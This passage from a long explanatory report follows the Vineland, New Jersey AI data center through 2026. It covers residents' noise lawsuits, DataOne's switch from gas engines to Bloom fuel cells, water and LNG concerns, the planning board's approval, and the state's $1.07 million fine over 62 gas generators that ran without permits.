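- **Private nuisance:** The plaintiffs must show that noise from DataOne's site unreasonably interferes with the use and enjoyment of their homes. A court can consider how loud and frequent the noise is, what the area was like before, and how useful the activity is. Montgomery bought his house 18 years ago, so DataOne can't argue that he moved to the noise.
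- **Public nuisance:** This covers harm to a right that the whole community shares. Private individuals normally have to show that they suffered a different kind of harm from the general public.
- **Negligence:** The plaintiffs must show that DataOne failed to take reasonable care, for example by not installing enough soundproofing, and that this failure harmed them.

The county's notice is most useful for the negligence claim, because it suggests that DataOne knew about the problem and kept operating. It doesn't decide the case, since New Jersey courts usually treat breaking a rule like this as evidence of negligence, not as proof.

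Faegre Drinker's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026), another law firm's briefing for developers, warns that plaintiffs will also look for gaps between what a company said at hearings and what neighbors experienced. In June 2024 a representative of the Vineland project told the planning board that "data centers almost have no noise to them at all", but the plan did not yet involve DataOne or a power plant. Beyney's promise at the town hall to meet the state's noise limits is better evidence of what DataOne told residents.

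The plaintiffs also need a judge to certify the class, which means finding that the residents' claims are similar enough to decide together. The residents' differing distances from the site could be a problem, because a house a quarter of a mile away would get about 12 decibels more noise than one a mile away, before accounting for trees, walls or wind.

Reports differ on whether the case is in federal or state court because there has been more than one case. Nuisance and negligence are matters of state law, and a federal court can generally hear such claims only when the parties are citizens of different states or countries. On June 12 the federal court questioned its jurisdiction because the plaintiffs had not adequately set out the citizenship of DataOne USA, a limited liability company. Such a company generally shares the citizenship of all its owners, so Northeast Precast's stake may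 make DataOne a citizen of New Jersey, like the plaintiffs. Montgomery and Gentile withdrew the suit without prejudice on June 19, leaving them free to refile.

By November, a class action against DataOne was before the New Jersey Superior Court, this time with three named plaintiffs. It is probably a new version of the May suit, though WHYY doesn't connect them. In the week of November 16, Judge James Swift refused to dismiss it at a hearing that a couple dozen residents attended. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The case can therefore continue, but Swift hasn't ruled on how loud the site is. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Laura Sheets, estimates that 1,000 residents within a mile and a half could be eligible to join.

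A different group of neighbors filed a second federal suit on December 2. Jason Hernandez, Amber Ayrer and Sharon Freeman, who all live within a mile of the data center, are suing Nebius and Microsoft as well as DataOne. Hernandez says that he soundproofed his five-year-old daughter's bedroom but that she still can't sleep.

| Case | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Proposed class | Status in early December 2026 |
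|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court, May 26 | Montgomery and Gentile | DataOne | Residents within 1 mile | Withdrawn June 19 |
| State Superior Court | Three residents | DataOne | About 1,000 people within 1.5 miles | Continuing after the judge refused to dismiss it |
| Federal court, December 2 (1:26-cv-15404) | Hernandez, Ayrer and Freeman | DataOne, Nebius and Microsoft | Possibly more than 10,000 people within about 3 miles | Newly filed |

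*A New Jersey AI data center disrupts a local neighborhood* (Richards, 2026) reports that the December suit adds two claims to the three from May. The first is that DataOne broke Vineland's noise ordinance, which makes any official noise reading especially important. The second is that operating the facility in a residential area is a nuisance in itself. This second claim looks harder to win because the planning board approved the project under the site's industrial zoning. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the two law firms behind the suit, also lists a trespass claim, but Richards does not.

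Suing Microsoft and Nebius brings in defendants with far more money, and probably makes it easier to stay in federal court, because federal rules for large class actions require only that one class member and one defendant be from different states or countries. Suing Microsoft also gives the plaintiffs more to prove, since it is only a customer. They allege that Microsoft helped fund and plan the facility and has its own engineers there. They want the court to stop operations unless the companies can run the data center without harming the neighborhood.

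Microsoft responded that it expects its suppliers to meet "all applicable legal and regulatory obligations", while Nebius and DataOne declined to comment.

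## The new power and water plan and the planning board's vote, May to August 2026

In May 2026, the month of the first noise lawsuit, DataOne dropped the gas-engine power plant it had designed for Vineland and switched to fuel cells. The planning board had not held a hearing on the engines. It heard the new plan on August 5 and approved it on August 17. The fuel cells should produce far less smog-forming pollution than the engines, but they would emit about as much carbon dioxide as a modern gas plant. The new cooling system needs city water.

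### From engines to fuel cells

The engines came from Bergen Engines, a Norwegian manufacturer whose machines often power cruise ships. The first order was for 12 engines in June 2025, according to Cleanview, an energy analytics firm. The order had grown to 36 by November, and the first four left Norway in December. The plan that went to the planning board included 32 of the engines, which would have supplied 85% of the site's electricity, and six emergency diesel generators.

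DataOne also wanted the engines for their waste heat. It planned to use the heat to extract moisture from the air, so that cooling the data center would take no water from the region's aquifer.

In May, Nebius announced a $2.6 billion partnership with Bloom Energy, a California company, for 328 MW of fuel cells. That is about $7.9 million per MW, though the price may include years of maintenance. The water plan also had to change because, according to WHYY, the site could make its own water only with engines. More than 400 fans would now do most of the cooling, with a misting spray on very hot days.

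The planning board's paperwork shows how the layout changed. The Vineland Planning Board (2026) listed the engine plan for a hearing on March 26, and its *Planning Board Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed it again for May 28. The board postponed both hearings.

| | Engine plan | Fuel cell plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main power source | 32 gas engines | Bloom fuel cells, about 300 MW |
| Space for the power plant | 165,805 sq ft building | Nine areas covering about 498,000 sq ft of ground |
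| Chiller building | 178,200 sq ft | 92,466 sq ft |
| Water treatment plant | 4,220 sq ft | 6,750 sq ft, plus three tanks |
| Source of cooling water | Moisture from the air | City supply |
| Reserve fuel | 1.5 million gallons of LNG | 1.5 million gallons of LNG |

The fuel cells cover at least three times as much ground as the engine building, even though five of the nine areas have two or three levels. Bloom typically sells its fuel cells in units of around 300 kilowatts, so Vineland would need about a thousand.

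Bloom's largest single site so far is an 80 MW installation in South Korea, a little over a quarter the size of the one planned for Vineland. A larger installation is mostly more copies of the same unit, so the chemistry doesn't change. The harder parts are supplying gas to a thousand units, maintaining them, and matching their output to the demand of a data center with little or no grid connection to absorb the difference.

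### Why DataOne gave up the engines

DataOne's lawyer, Michael Fralinger, told the planning board that the company had scrapped the engines because of public outcry over their potential emissions. Another reason, according to public records that Floodlight reviewed, was that the DEP had found multiple deficiencies in DataOne's air permit application for the engines. DataOne withdrew the application in May.

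Both accounts can be true, and the dates don't show which mattered more. Cleanview reports that DataOne emailed the DEP in March about evaluating other ways to generate power. That was the month of the viral noise video and the rally in the park, but the company may already have known that its permit was in trouble.

The permit would have been hard to get even if nobody had protested. New Jersey classifies a facility as a "major source" if it can emit more than 25 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can worsen asthma (Simon 2026, *REVEALED*). A major source needs extensive environmental reviews, the best available pollution controls and a public comment period before construction. To stay under 25 tons, a 300 MW plant running all year would have to emit less than 0.02 pounds per MWh, and gas engines usually emit several times that even with good catalytic controls. Microsoft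 was waiting for its computers, so DataOne had a strong reason to avoid that process.

### How a fuel cell makes electricity

Bloom's machines are solid oxide fuel cells. Each cell is a thin ceramic plate with a coating on both sides, and it operates at roughly 800°C (about 1,500°F). It works in four steps:

1. Hot air flows over one side of the plate. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons and becomes electrically charged particles called ions.
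2. The ceramic lets the oxygen ions through but blocks electrons, so the ions cross to the other side.
3. There they meet natural gas that has already reacted with steam to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide. The oxygen combines with both, which produces water vapor and carbon dioxide and releases electrons.
4. The electrons can return to the air side only through an outside circuit. Their flow is the electric current.

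A single cell produces about a volt, so the manufacturer stacks many together. Bloom's units need some water at start-up to supply the steam in step 3. Once running, they can reuse the water vapor that the reaction makes.

For methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, the whole process comes to:

$$CH_4 + 2O_2 \rightarrow CO_2 + 2H_2O$$

This is also the equation for burning methane, so a pound of gas produces the same amount of carbon dioxide in a fuel cell as in a flame. A fuel cell can emit less carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour only by getting more electricity out of the gas.

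Avoiding a flame greatly reduces nitrogen oxides, which form when combustion is hot enough for the nitrogen and oxygen in air to combine. Bloom's data sheet lists about 0.0017 pounds per MWh, which would be a little over 2 tons a year at 300 MW. Sulfur pollution is also very low because the units filter sulfur out of the gas before it can damage the cells. The change of plan is an improvement for people worried about asthma.

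### The carbon figure

At the August 5 hearing, Marisa Blackshire, Bloom's vice president of environment and regulatory law, confirmed under cross-examination that the Vineland plant would emit about 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year. That is nearly a million metric tons, or what more than 200,000 typical American cars emit in a year.

To compare the plant with others, it helps to divide by the electricity it would produce. Running at 300 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would generate 2.628 million MWh:

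$$\frac{2{,}190{,}000{,}000 \text{ pounds}}{2{,}628{,}000 \text{ MWh}} \approx 833 \text{ pounds per MWh}$$

Bloom's data sheet gives a range of 679 to 833 pounds per MWh for units running on natural gas. The testimony's figure matches the top of that range exactly, so whoever calculated it almost certainly assumed full output all year and the least efficient performance on the sheet. Fuel cells lose efficiency with age, so new ones would do better. At 679 pounds per MWh, the annual total would be about 1.78 billion pounds.

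| Source of electricity | Pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Vineland fuel cells, from the testimony | 833 |
| Bloom's data sheet | 679 to 833 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | 750 to 800 |
| Average for the part of the grid that includes New Jersey | 600 to 660 |

A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine, which makes it the most efficient common type of gas plant. Bloom's cells would be somewhat more efficient than a combined-cycle plant when new and somewhat less efficient when old. Fralinger said that fuel cells release less carbon than "traditional power generation", which is true if the comparison is with coal plants and older gas plants, but not clearly true if it is with a new gas plant.

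The grid average is lower mainly because nuclear plants supply much of the region's power. But it isn't quite the right comparison, because if the data center drew 300 MW from the grid, the nuclear plants would produce no more than they do now, and gas plants would probably supply most of the extra power. Generating the power on site may therefore add little more carbon than connecting the data center to the grid. Either option would add a great deal of carbon compared with not building it.

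In the spring, Beyney had made a much bolder claim for the engines, saying that pollution controls would cut emissions by 95% and that the site would also capture carbon dioxide, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*. "We're not polluting more than 200 cows," he said. A cow emits roughly 220 pounds of methane a year, which warms the climate about as much as 3 tons of carbon dioxide. On that basis, the fuel cells' 2.19 billion pounds would have the same warming effect as the methane from about 350,000 cows. Blackshire's figure includes no reduction for carbon capture, so DataOne has evidently dropped or postponed that part of the plan.

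### How much water the site would use

An engineer for DataOne testified that the project would draw about 8 million gallons of city water a year. That averages about 22,000 gallons a day, roughly what 70 American households use. Vineland's water utility supplies more than 3 billion gallons a year, so the data center would use about 0.3% of the supply. Some hyperscale data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day.

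An earlier figure was as high as 20 million gallons, which would still be less than 1% of the city's annual supply. Nebius tells residents that the site will need about seven Olympic swimming pools of water a year, or about 4.6 million gallons at roughly 660,000 gallons per pool. That is little more than half of the engineer's estimate. Nebius may be leaving out the misting or counting water stored on site. The engineer's figure is better to use because he gave it at a hearing where opponents could question the witnesses.

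The 8-million-gallon figure is also physically plausible, though very low for a site this size. Evaporating a gallon of water carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 8 million gallons would remove about 20,000 MWh. At full power, the site would produce around 2.6 million MWh of heat a year. Evaporation would therefore remove less than 1% of the heat, and fans blowing outside air would have to remove the rest.

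The yearly average understates water use in hot weather. If all 8 million gallons went into misting on 60 hot days, the site would use about 133,000 gallons on each of them, six times the average. With only 30 such days, it would use about 267,000 gallons a day. Even the higher figure is only about 3% of what the city supplies on an average day, but the demand would come when households and farms also need the most water, perhaps during a drought like the one Vineland was in that August.

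### The aquifer and the water that leaves the site

The Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, which extends under most of southern New Jersey, consists mainly of sand and gravel. In most places no thick layer of clay covers it, so rain soaks straight down and refills it quickly, but spilled chemicals can also reach it easily. The same water feeds the streams and wetlands of the Pinelands, so heavy pumping in one place can lower the water level in shallow wells and nearby streams.

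DataOne's earlier promise to take no water from the aquifer does not apply to the new plan. Vineland's utility pumps its water from wells, mostly in the same aquifer, so cooling with city water would still draw on it. But the pumping would happen at the city's wells rather than beside the farms on Lincoln Avenue, so the data center's cooling would be less likely to dry up a neighbor's shallow well.

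Changes in where rain goes may affect the aquifer more than the use of cooling water. According to the Vineland Planning Board, the June 2025 plan covered about 2.5 million square feet, or 57 acres, with buildings and paving. At around 45 inches of rain a year, about 70 million gallons would fall on that surface, nearly nine times the planned cooling water. Some of that rain would have evaporated from open ground anyway. Whether the rest reaches the aquifer depends on the stormwater system, which uses planted basins with specially mixed soil to filter and absorb runoff. Zac Landicini of Sustain SJ thinks the design is poor and that heavy rain will run into streets and neighbors' basements. If he is right, the aquifer would also lose that water.

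Neither Landicini nor Casandia Bellevue, a lawyer with the environmental group Earthjustice, has had a clear answer about wastewater. Closed-loop cooling reuses the same water, but operators usually add chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, and they flush the pipes at the start and occasionally afterward. Landicini assumes the flushed water will go to the local sewage authority and says DataOne has been vague about how often this will happen. Bellevue asked what the water would contain and whether it could endanger groundwater or the city's supply.

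The loop also needs topping up. ANJEC's *AI Data Centers* (2026), a fact sheet from an association of New Jersey's local environmental commissions, says closed-loop systems can lose 25% of their water a month. That figure comes from an advocacy group's report and seems high for a properly maintained loop. If the Vineland loop held 500,000 gallons, it would lose 1.5 million gallons a year at that rate. DataOne could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the loop's volume, flushing schedule and additives.

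### The gas tank

DataOne would keep 1.5 million gallons of LNG to power the site if the pipeline fails. A full supply would last roughly two and a half days, judging by the plant's expected emissions. A gallon of LNG produces just under 10 pounds of carbon dioxide, and by Bloom's figures the plant would emit about 6 million pounds a day.

Eric Reaman, chief executive of the tank's manufacturer, Cashman Preload Cryogenics, testified that LNG can't ignite inside the tank because there is no oxygen or ignition source there. He also described fire-resistant concrete, leak and heat detectors, and an automatic shut-off system.

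Reaman is right about the inside of the tank, so calling it a bomb, as one neighbor did, is misleading. The greater danger is a leak. LNG is kept at about -260°F, and when it escapes it boils into a cold vapor that is at first heavier than air and can spread along the ground. The vapor can burn once it has mixed with enough air. In the open it usually burns as a flash fire, but in a confined space it can explode. The detectors and shut-off system would reduce the size of a leak, but one could still happen.

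The usual protection is distance, and NFPA 59A, the main American safety standard for LNG, requires developers to calculate how far heat and vapor from a spill could reach and to keep the public out of that area. Neighbors would learn more from that calculation than from Reaman's general assurances, especially since he was defending his own company's product. The Vineland Planning Board also listed an LNG filling station in the August plan, which suggests that tanker trucks would deliver the fuel. LNG can also leak while it is being transferred from trucks.

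### The first hearing and the stop-construction orders

The board expected a large crowd on August 5 and moved the hearing to the Landis Theater, according to the Vineland Planning Board's *Special Meeting Planning Board Agenda* (2026). DataOne's witnesses testified and answered cross-examination for six hours. The hearing ended at midnight before any member of the public could speak, and many people had already left. Landicini said people in the room felt Fralinger was dwelling on minor details to "run out the clock". A plan for an unusual power plant needs a lot of technical testimony, but the schedule meant residents had to return another night to be heard.

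Blackshire told the hearing that Bloom's technology was quieter than a hair dryer, a comparison that presumably describes one unit. A thousand identical machines at the same distance would be 30 decibels louder than one, and the 400 fans make noise as well. The machines would be spread over several acres and mostly farther from any given house, so the total would be lower. Only a study of the complete site could predict the noise at the nearest homes.

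DataOne had started work on equipment the board had not approved. In August, before the final vote, the city issued two stop-construction orders, one for the LNG tank and one for the fuel cells. Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet with an investment arm, had first reported the fuel cell work on X, and Sustain SJ had urged the city to act. In one order, the city wrote that DataOne "did work without first obtaining a construction permit" and that the city had no approvals or plans for Bloom units.

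DataOne told WHYY that the notices were "limited to equipment placement work under the approved site plan" and that the pause would not delay the project. It is unclear which approved plan covered this equipment. The minutes of the June 2025 meeting describe three power buildings and some smaller gas generators, but no fuel cells or LNG tank.

Ben Raabe, who runs a contracting company, told WHYY that large projects regularly start work before they have the permits for it. Officials may approve grading and utility work while they are still reviewing the structures, and crews can end up doing work that the permits don't cover. Some developers also take a calculated risk that the remaining approvals will arrive before anyone notices. DataOne had good reason to take that risk, because ignoring both orders could have cost it $4,000 a day, while Nebius' contract with Microsoft averages about $9.5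 million a day over five years.

Days after the orders, Nebius told investors the site was on track without having disclosed them, Hunterbrook reported, according to Newsquawk's *Nebius (NBIS) told investors the Vineland Data Center was on track*. Hunterbrook's investment arm may profit from such reports, but the orders are real, and WHYY has seen them. Whether Nebius had to disclose them depends on how much delay it expected, and DataOne was publicly saying there would be none.

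### The vote of August 17

A couple of hundred people came back to the theater on August 17. Dozens asked the board to reject the plan, and nobody from the public spoke in favor. Eric Rodriguez, a resident, said, "There's a lot of questions, and a lot of answers we're still waiting on." Shortly before midnight the board approved the plan 8 to 1, and the audience booed.

According to WHYY, the majority argued that the board should approve the project because local zoning allowed it and it needed no variances. In New Jersey, a developer who wants a variance, which is an exception to zoning rules, has to justify it and show that it won't substantially harm the public. That gives a board a reason to weigh wider effects. DataOne didn't ask for any variances, so the board could do little beyond questioning drainage, safety and access on the site and attaching conditions.

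The argument depends on treating a 300 MW power plant and a large LNG tank as part of a permitted data center. The board had already accepted gas power buildings there in 2025, so objecting in 2026 was awkward. Nichole Gardner, co-chair of Sustain SJ, said board members were using the zoning to ignore "flawed designs" and risks to public safety.

John Casadia, who had voted for the 2025 plan, cast the only vote against the new one. Complaints that DataOne had not been transparent persuaded him, and he wanted a "thorough investigation" of the environmental effects first. The board might have met his objection without rejecting a plan that followed the rules, by delaying the vote for an independent study.

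After the vote, DataOne said the site would operate at full capacity later in 2026, but Nebius has since put off its last deliveries to 2027.

### Would residents' bills stay the same?

Nebius promises "zero impact on area ratepayers". Fralinger was more careful at the first hearing, saying that existing electricity and gas customers would not subsidize the project. *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads* (McKillop, 2026) reports that the New Jersey Business & Industry Association supports this kind of project because it brings its own power while demand is straining the regional grid.

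The claim is mostly sound for electricity if the site is off the grid. A data center that takes nothing from the grid doesn't compete with households for power or require new transmission lines. But DataOne has not always planned to stay off the grid. In June 2025, the applicant told the board that it would draw about 5 MW from Vineland's substation in the short term and was trying to get more from a high-voltage Atlantic City Electric line beside the site. It called a mix of on-site and grid power the "ideal scenario". WHYY reported in August that the fuel cells would supply "the majority" of the site's energy, so the rest could come from the grid. A 5 MW connection would hardly affect anyone's bill, but a much larger one could unless DataOne paid the full cost of the extra equipment and power.

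Gas has received less attention. Bloom's carbon figure implies that the site would use about as much gas as 200,000 gas-heated homes. The pipeline already exists, and the applicant said in 2025 that South Jersey Gas was helping to secure enough supply. A customer this large could lower other people's bills by sharing the network's fixed costs, or raise them if the utility had to expand the network and charged everyone for it. The site would also add slightly to regional gas demand, which affects electricity prices too. The net effect on a household may well be small, but no one can guarantee it will be zero. Residents would be better protected if the utility's contract with the site required DataOne or Nebius to pay for any upgrades.

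### The state permit and the chance of an appeal

The planning board's approval did not settle whether the fuel cells need an air permit from the DEP. Blackshire testified that New Jersey exempts the cells because their emissions are so low. Bellevue believes DataOne must get a permit before construction and a certificate to operate. State law requires both for generators of 37 kilowatts or more, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026).

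A single Bloom unit is several times larger than that, so whether it needs a permit depends on whether a fuel cell counts as that kind of generator or falls under an exemption. A thousand units may also emit a significant amount together even if each emits little. On Bloom's figures, their nitrogen oxides would still be far below the 25-ton threshold, so even if Bellevue is right, the fuel cells would probably need a simpler permit than the engines. Other states may treat the technology differently. Hunterbrook's *Bloom's Big Lie* reports that a project for the software company Oracle in New Mexico has no approved air permit for its fuel cells, which has contributed to a long delay.

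In late August the DEP said it had issued no permits for power generators at the Vineland site and was not reviewing any applications. A month later, DataOne said it had "the necessary approvals in place" for the fuel cells (Simon 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*). Unless the DEP approved them in between, DataOne was probably referring to the planning board's vote and the exemption Bloom claims. DataOne also said it was discussing with the DEP when to switch to fuel cells. By then the DEP had fined the company over the temporary gas generators.

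Opponents could have challenged the planning board's decision in Superior Court, normally within 45 days of the official notice. News coverage of the project through early December mentions no appeal, and the usual deadline has very likely passed.

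## The gas generators that ran without permits, and the state's fine, July to December 2026

DataOne planned a permanent power plant for Vineland, first with engines and then with fuel cells. In the meantime, it ran the site on 62 natural gas generators, each about the size of a tractor-trailer, none of which had a state air permit. On September 22, 2026, the DEP fined the company $1.07 million and gave it 45 days to get permits or shut the generators down.

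### Why the site needed temporary power

The data center's computers arrived before its power plant. Cleanview lists the first phase as operating since 2025, and Nebius delivered its first capacity to Microsoft in November of that year. The first permanent engines didn't leave Norway until December, and DataOne never got a permit for them. The public grid could not supply enough power. New Jersey 101.5 reported that Atlantic City Electric would provide about 5 MW, while Epoch AI estimates that the first part of the site needs 70 MW.

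A mobile generator is an engine and an alternator in a container on wheels. A crew can park a row of them, connect them to a gas pipeline and have power within weeks. Buyers of large gas turbines may wait years, partly because so many data center developers now want their own power. Nearly 60 data centers in the United States plan to build gas plants, according to Cleanview research cited by Floodlight. Elon Musk's data centers near the border of Tennessee and Mississippi pioneered the approach. But small engines usually make more noise and pollution per MWh than a permanent plant.

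Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) puts the generators' combined capacity at nearly 123 MW, or about 2 MW each. DataOne started 16 generators in October 2025, a month before Nebius delivered its first batch of capacity. It started another 16 in early February, the month of the second batch, so it was probably adding generators as the computers arrived. Those 32 generators could produce about 63 MW. With 5 MW from the grid, the total was close to Epoch AI's estimate. The other 30 gave DataOne spare capacity for breakdowns, maintenance and later deliveries.

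### What the law requires, and why it applies before installation

Under New Jersey's Air Pollution Control Act, the owner of a generator of 37 kilowatts or more needs a preconstruction permit to install it and an operating certificate to run it. Each of DataOne's generators has more than 50 times that capacity.

Gas engines emit carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, formaldehyde, fine particles and some unburned methane. Nitrogen oxides matter most here because research links them to asthma, heart attacks and early death. The generators stand about a mile from two schools.

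A review before installation lets regulators calculate how much pollution will reach the neighbors and require catalysts, taller exhaust stacks or fewer machines. Making these changes later costs more. Regulators also have less leverage once a business depends on the equipment, because refusing a permit then means shutting the equipment down.

For the same reason, the law covers what a site could emit at full use, not only what it has emitted so far. Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers University, and Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each analyzed technical data on the generators for Simon. Both concluded that the fleet could emit more than 1,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly twice what the state allows its largest emitter, the Linden Cogeneration power plant, and more than half of what New Jersey's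 power sector emits.

The estimate of 1,500 tons works out to about 24 tons for each of the 62 generators, so two of them would have been enough to pass the 25-ton threshold for a major source and require the state's most demanding review. It also works out to about 2.8 pounds per MWh, which is plausible for gas engines without catalytic controls. Bloom's fuel cells emit less than a thousandth of that, according to its data sheet.

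### Floodlight's drone flight

Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed the generators on August 27, 2026, in an investigation published with The Guardian. Its reporters had flown a drone with a thermal camera alongside the site the week before and counted 62 generators, at least 45 of them running. Earlier drone footage from a data intelligence company appeared to show 25 running in late June.

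A running engine heats its exhaust and radiator well above the temperature of the air, and a thermal camera records the difference. From the air, the camera can also see over the perimeter wall that blocks the view from the road. The images are good evidence of how many machines were hot at one moment, but they don't show how much electricity each was producing, what was in the exhaust or how long it had been running. An engine also stays warm for a while after it stops, so some of the hot machines may have been off. There were only two flights to compare, so the rise from 25 to 45 could partly reflect the time of day or the weather, since cooling takes more power in the heat.

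Thermal images also can't show whether a generator has a permit, so the reporters relied on the DEP, which confirmed that it had issued none and had no applications under review. The EPA told them that New Jersey was responsible for the site's air permits.

The DEP was already looking into the generators when the article appeared, having seen them at an inspection on July 29, four weeks earlier. It had not told the public, and in late August its spokesperson said the agency had yet to make "a full compliance determination". The fine followed less than a month later, and the publicity may have hurried the decision.

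### When the generators started

When the DEP announced the fine, it said that the generators "were not observed" at its previous inspection, in December 2025. Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*, reports the DEP as saying that they were not there at all. Simon obtained a letter that DataOne sent to the DEP after the July inspection, which contradicts the stronger claim and gives dates for the whole fleet.

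| Date | Generators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First ones arrive | DataOne's letter |
| October 2025 | 16 start running | DataOne's letter; maintenance logs also point to October |
| December 2025 | None observed | DEP inspection |
| Early February 2026 | Another 16 start | DataOne's letter |
| June 2026 | All 62 have run | DataOne's letter |
| Late June 2026 | About 25 running at once | Thermal images |
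| July 29, 2026 | 62 installed | DEP inspection |
| August 2026 | At least 45 running at once | Thermal images |

DataOne's dates are more convincing. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long it had been running equipment without a permit. In November 2025, Nebius was also delivering working computers that needed far more power than the 5 MW planned from the grid, and the Groetsch family's noise complaints began the same month. At least 16 generators were almost certainly on the site in December. The inspectors may have visited a different part of the site or mistaken the generators for construction equipment. The DEP declined to comment.

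Tiffany Leone-Vespa, one of the neighbors, asked how a company could install and run 62 generators without anyone acting. "Clearly somebody wasn't doing their job," she said. Residents had sent the Cumberland County Department of Health more than 100 noise complaints since March, often naming generators as the suspected source. But the county handles noise and the DEP handles air permits, so the complaints may never have reached the DEP.

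### How much they emitted

By the July inspection, the generators had run for a combined total of more than 46,000 hours, according to DataOne's letter. Jin's best estimate is that they emitted about 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, which would put the site among New Jersey's five largest emitters in 2025. If her estimate covers the same hours, each machine emitted about 6 pounds an hour. At that rate, 62 machines running all year would emit about 1,650 tons, so her two figures are consistent.

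The hours also show that most of the generators were idle at first. Mid-October to July 29 is about 6,900 hours, so on average only about seven were running at a time. At least 45 were running in August. If they ran at about the same load as before, the site was emitting pollution more than six times as fast as its earlier average. Neighbors who thought conditions had worsened over the summer may well have been right.

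### How the DEP arrived at $1.07 million

The DEP issued an Administrative Order and Notice of Civil Administrative Penalty Assessment, which combines instructions with a fine. Governor Mikie Sherrill announced it and called the fine "the largest in state history", according to *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026). The DEP commissioner, Ed Potosnak, described it more precisely as the largest enforcement action against a data center in the state.

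The fine comes to about $17,000 per generator. New Jersey's penalty rules base the amount on which provision a company broke and how often. State law caps the penalty for a first offense at $10,000, so the DEP probably treated installing each generator without a preconstruction permit and running it without a certificate as separate offenses.

The law also lets the DEP treat each day of a violation as a separate offense. The 46,000 hours equal more than 1,900 days of one generator running nonstop, which would have allowed a fine of more than $19 million even at the first-offense rate. The DEP evidently did not charge by the day. Federal law allows penalties of more than $100,000 a day for each violation, but the EPA left the case to the state.

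DataOne had 45 days to apply for and obtain the permits or stop the generators. The DEP let the generators keep running until the deadline, which was November 6 counting from September 22. If 45 of them ran around the clock for those 45 days, they would add 48,600 hours, slightly more than all the generators had run before the July inspection. That could have doubled the pollution that led to the fine.

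Buckheit told Simon that DataOne was probably "breathing a sigh of relief" because the DEP had let it carry on. Matt Williams of Sustain SJ said $1 million "does not affect companies like DataOne" and an immediate shutdown would have been the right response. A shutdown would have cut power to most of the computers already in use, and DataOne would probably have challenged it in court. That explains the DEP's caution, but a permit review before installation is meant to prevent this situation.

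### The fine and the value of finishing on time

The Microsoft contract averages about $9.5 million a day over five years, but only about a sixth of the planned computing was running in the summer of 2026. A sixth of the contract is about $1.6 million a day, so the fine equals about 16 hours of revenue at that level, or less than three hours at the full contract rate. That revenue goes to Nebius, while the DEP fined DataOne, whose rent is not public.

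If DataOne had left the computers off until the first fuel cells were ready in the fall of 2026, Nebius would have lost most of a year's payments on the first two batches, probably several hundred million dollars. The fine works out to about $23 for each hour that a generator ran before the inspection, or about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at full output. A company that expected a fine of this size would have had little financial reason to wait for a permit.

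Buckheit thinks the industry "values speed to market more than almost anything else". In August, he said companies like DataOne "seem to believe that it's better to ask for forgiveness than for permission", and predicted DataOne would keep running the generators until someone ordered it to stop. Stevi Groetsch, who lives less than a mile away, asked why residents should trust a company to follow the other rules after it had broken one.

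### DataOne's defense

DataOne told the DEP that the generators did not need permits. After the fine, the company said it disagreed with the "temporary generator determination" but would apply for permits. It did not respond to the emissions estimates and only repeated that fuel cells would replace the generators.

The company's emphasis on the word "temporary" suggests it might argue that the generators were mobile equipment. Federal rules generally treat a portable engine that way, exempting it from the permits a power plant needs, if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months. Musk's company xAI relied on a similar argument for its turbines in Memphis, and local health officials accepted it for a time. The defense would be weak in Vineland because the first generators, by DataOne's own dates, had been on the site for about a year when the DEP inspected it, and the generators were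 together serving as a power plant.

Buckheit believes DataOne broke state and federal law, because it needed a final permit "before bringing those generators onsite, and certainly before firing them up". His view carries some weight because he has long experience enforcing these rules and served under several Republican administrations, but no court has ruled on the question.

### Where things stood in December 2026

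DataOne could apply for the permits that the DEP's order required, but obtaining them for the full fleet by November 6 was close to impossible because of the review required for a major source. A smaller fleet with better controls might have qualified for a simpler permit. But even with catalysts that removed 90% of the nitrogen oxides, only about ten of the generators could run all year without emitting more than 25 tons of them in total. In practice, DataOne had to replace most of the generators or turn them off, unless the DEP gave it more time.

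On November 12, Nebius told shareholders that DataOne was retiring some of the generators. Scott (2026), in *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Powers Up First Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Block*, had reported on October 25 that the first group of replacement fuel cells was running. It is unclear from the article how many generators that group could replace, and most of the planned 300 MW was still to come.

The gap between the two power sources helps explain why Nebius postponed its remaining deliveries to the second quarter of 2027. If the state's order led the companies to retire the generators sooner, it cost them far more than the fine did, since Nebius may owe Microsoft compensation for late capacity. Vineland was only one cause of Nebius' troubles. According to *Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report, a lack of power connections pushed part of the company's planned capacity into 2027.

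Nebius' quarterly revenue had risen 571%, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026), but its shares fell again by a double-digit percentage. The delays also affected Microsoft. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that late suppliers had held down its spending on AI infrastructure, and the company cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

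DataOne could ask for an administrative hearing over the fine, but in September its spokesperson would not say whether it planned to, and news coverage through early December reports neither an appeal nor a payment. The company might also settle for a smaller amount. In 2021, the DEP reduced an air pollution penalty against Vineland's own electric utility from $77,800 to $58,350, according to a City of Vineland (2021) resolution. The same 25% reduction would bring DataOne's fine to about $800,000.

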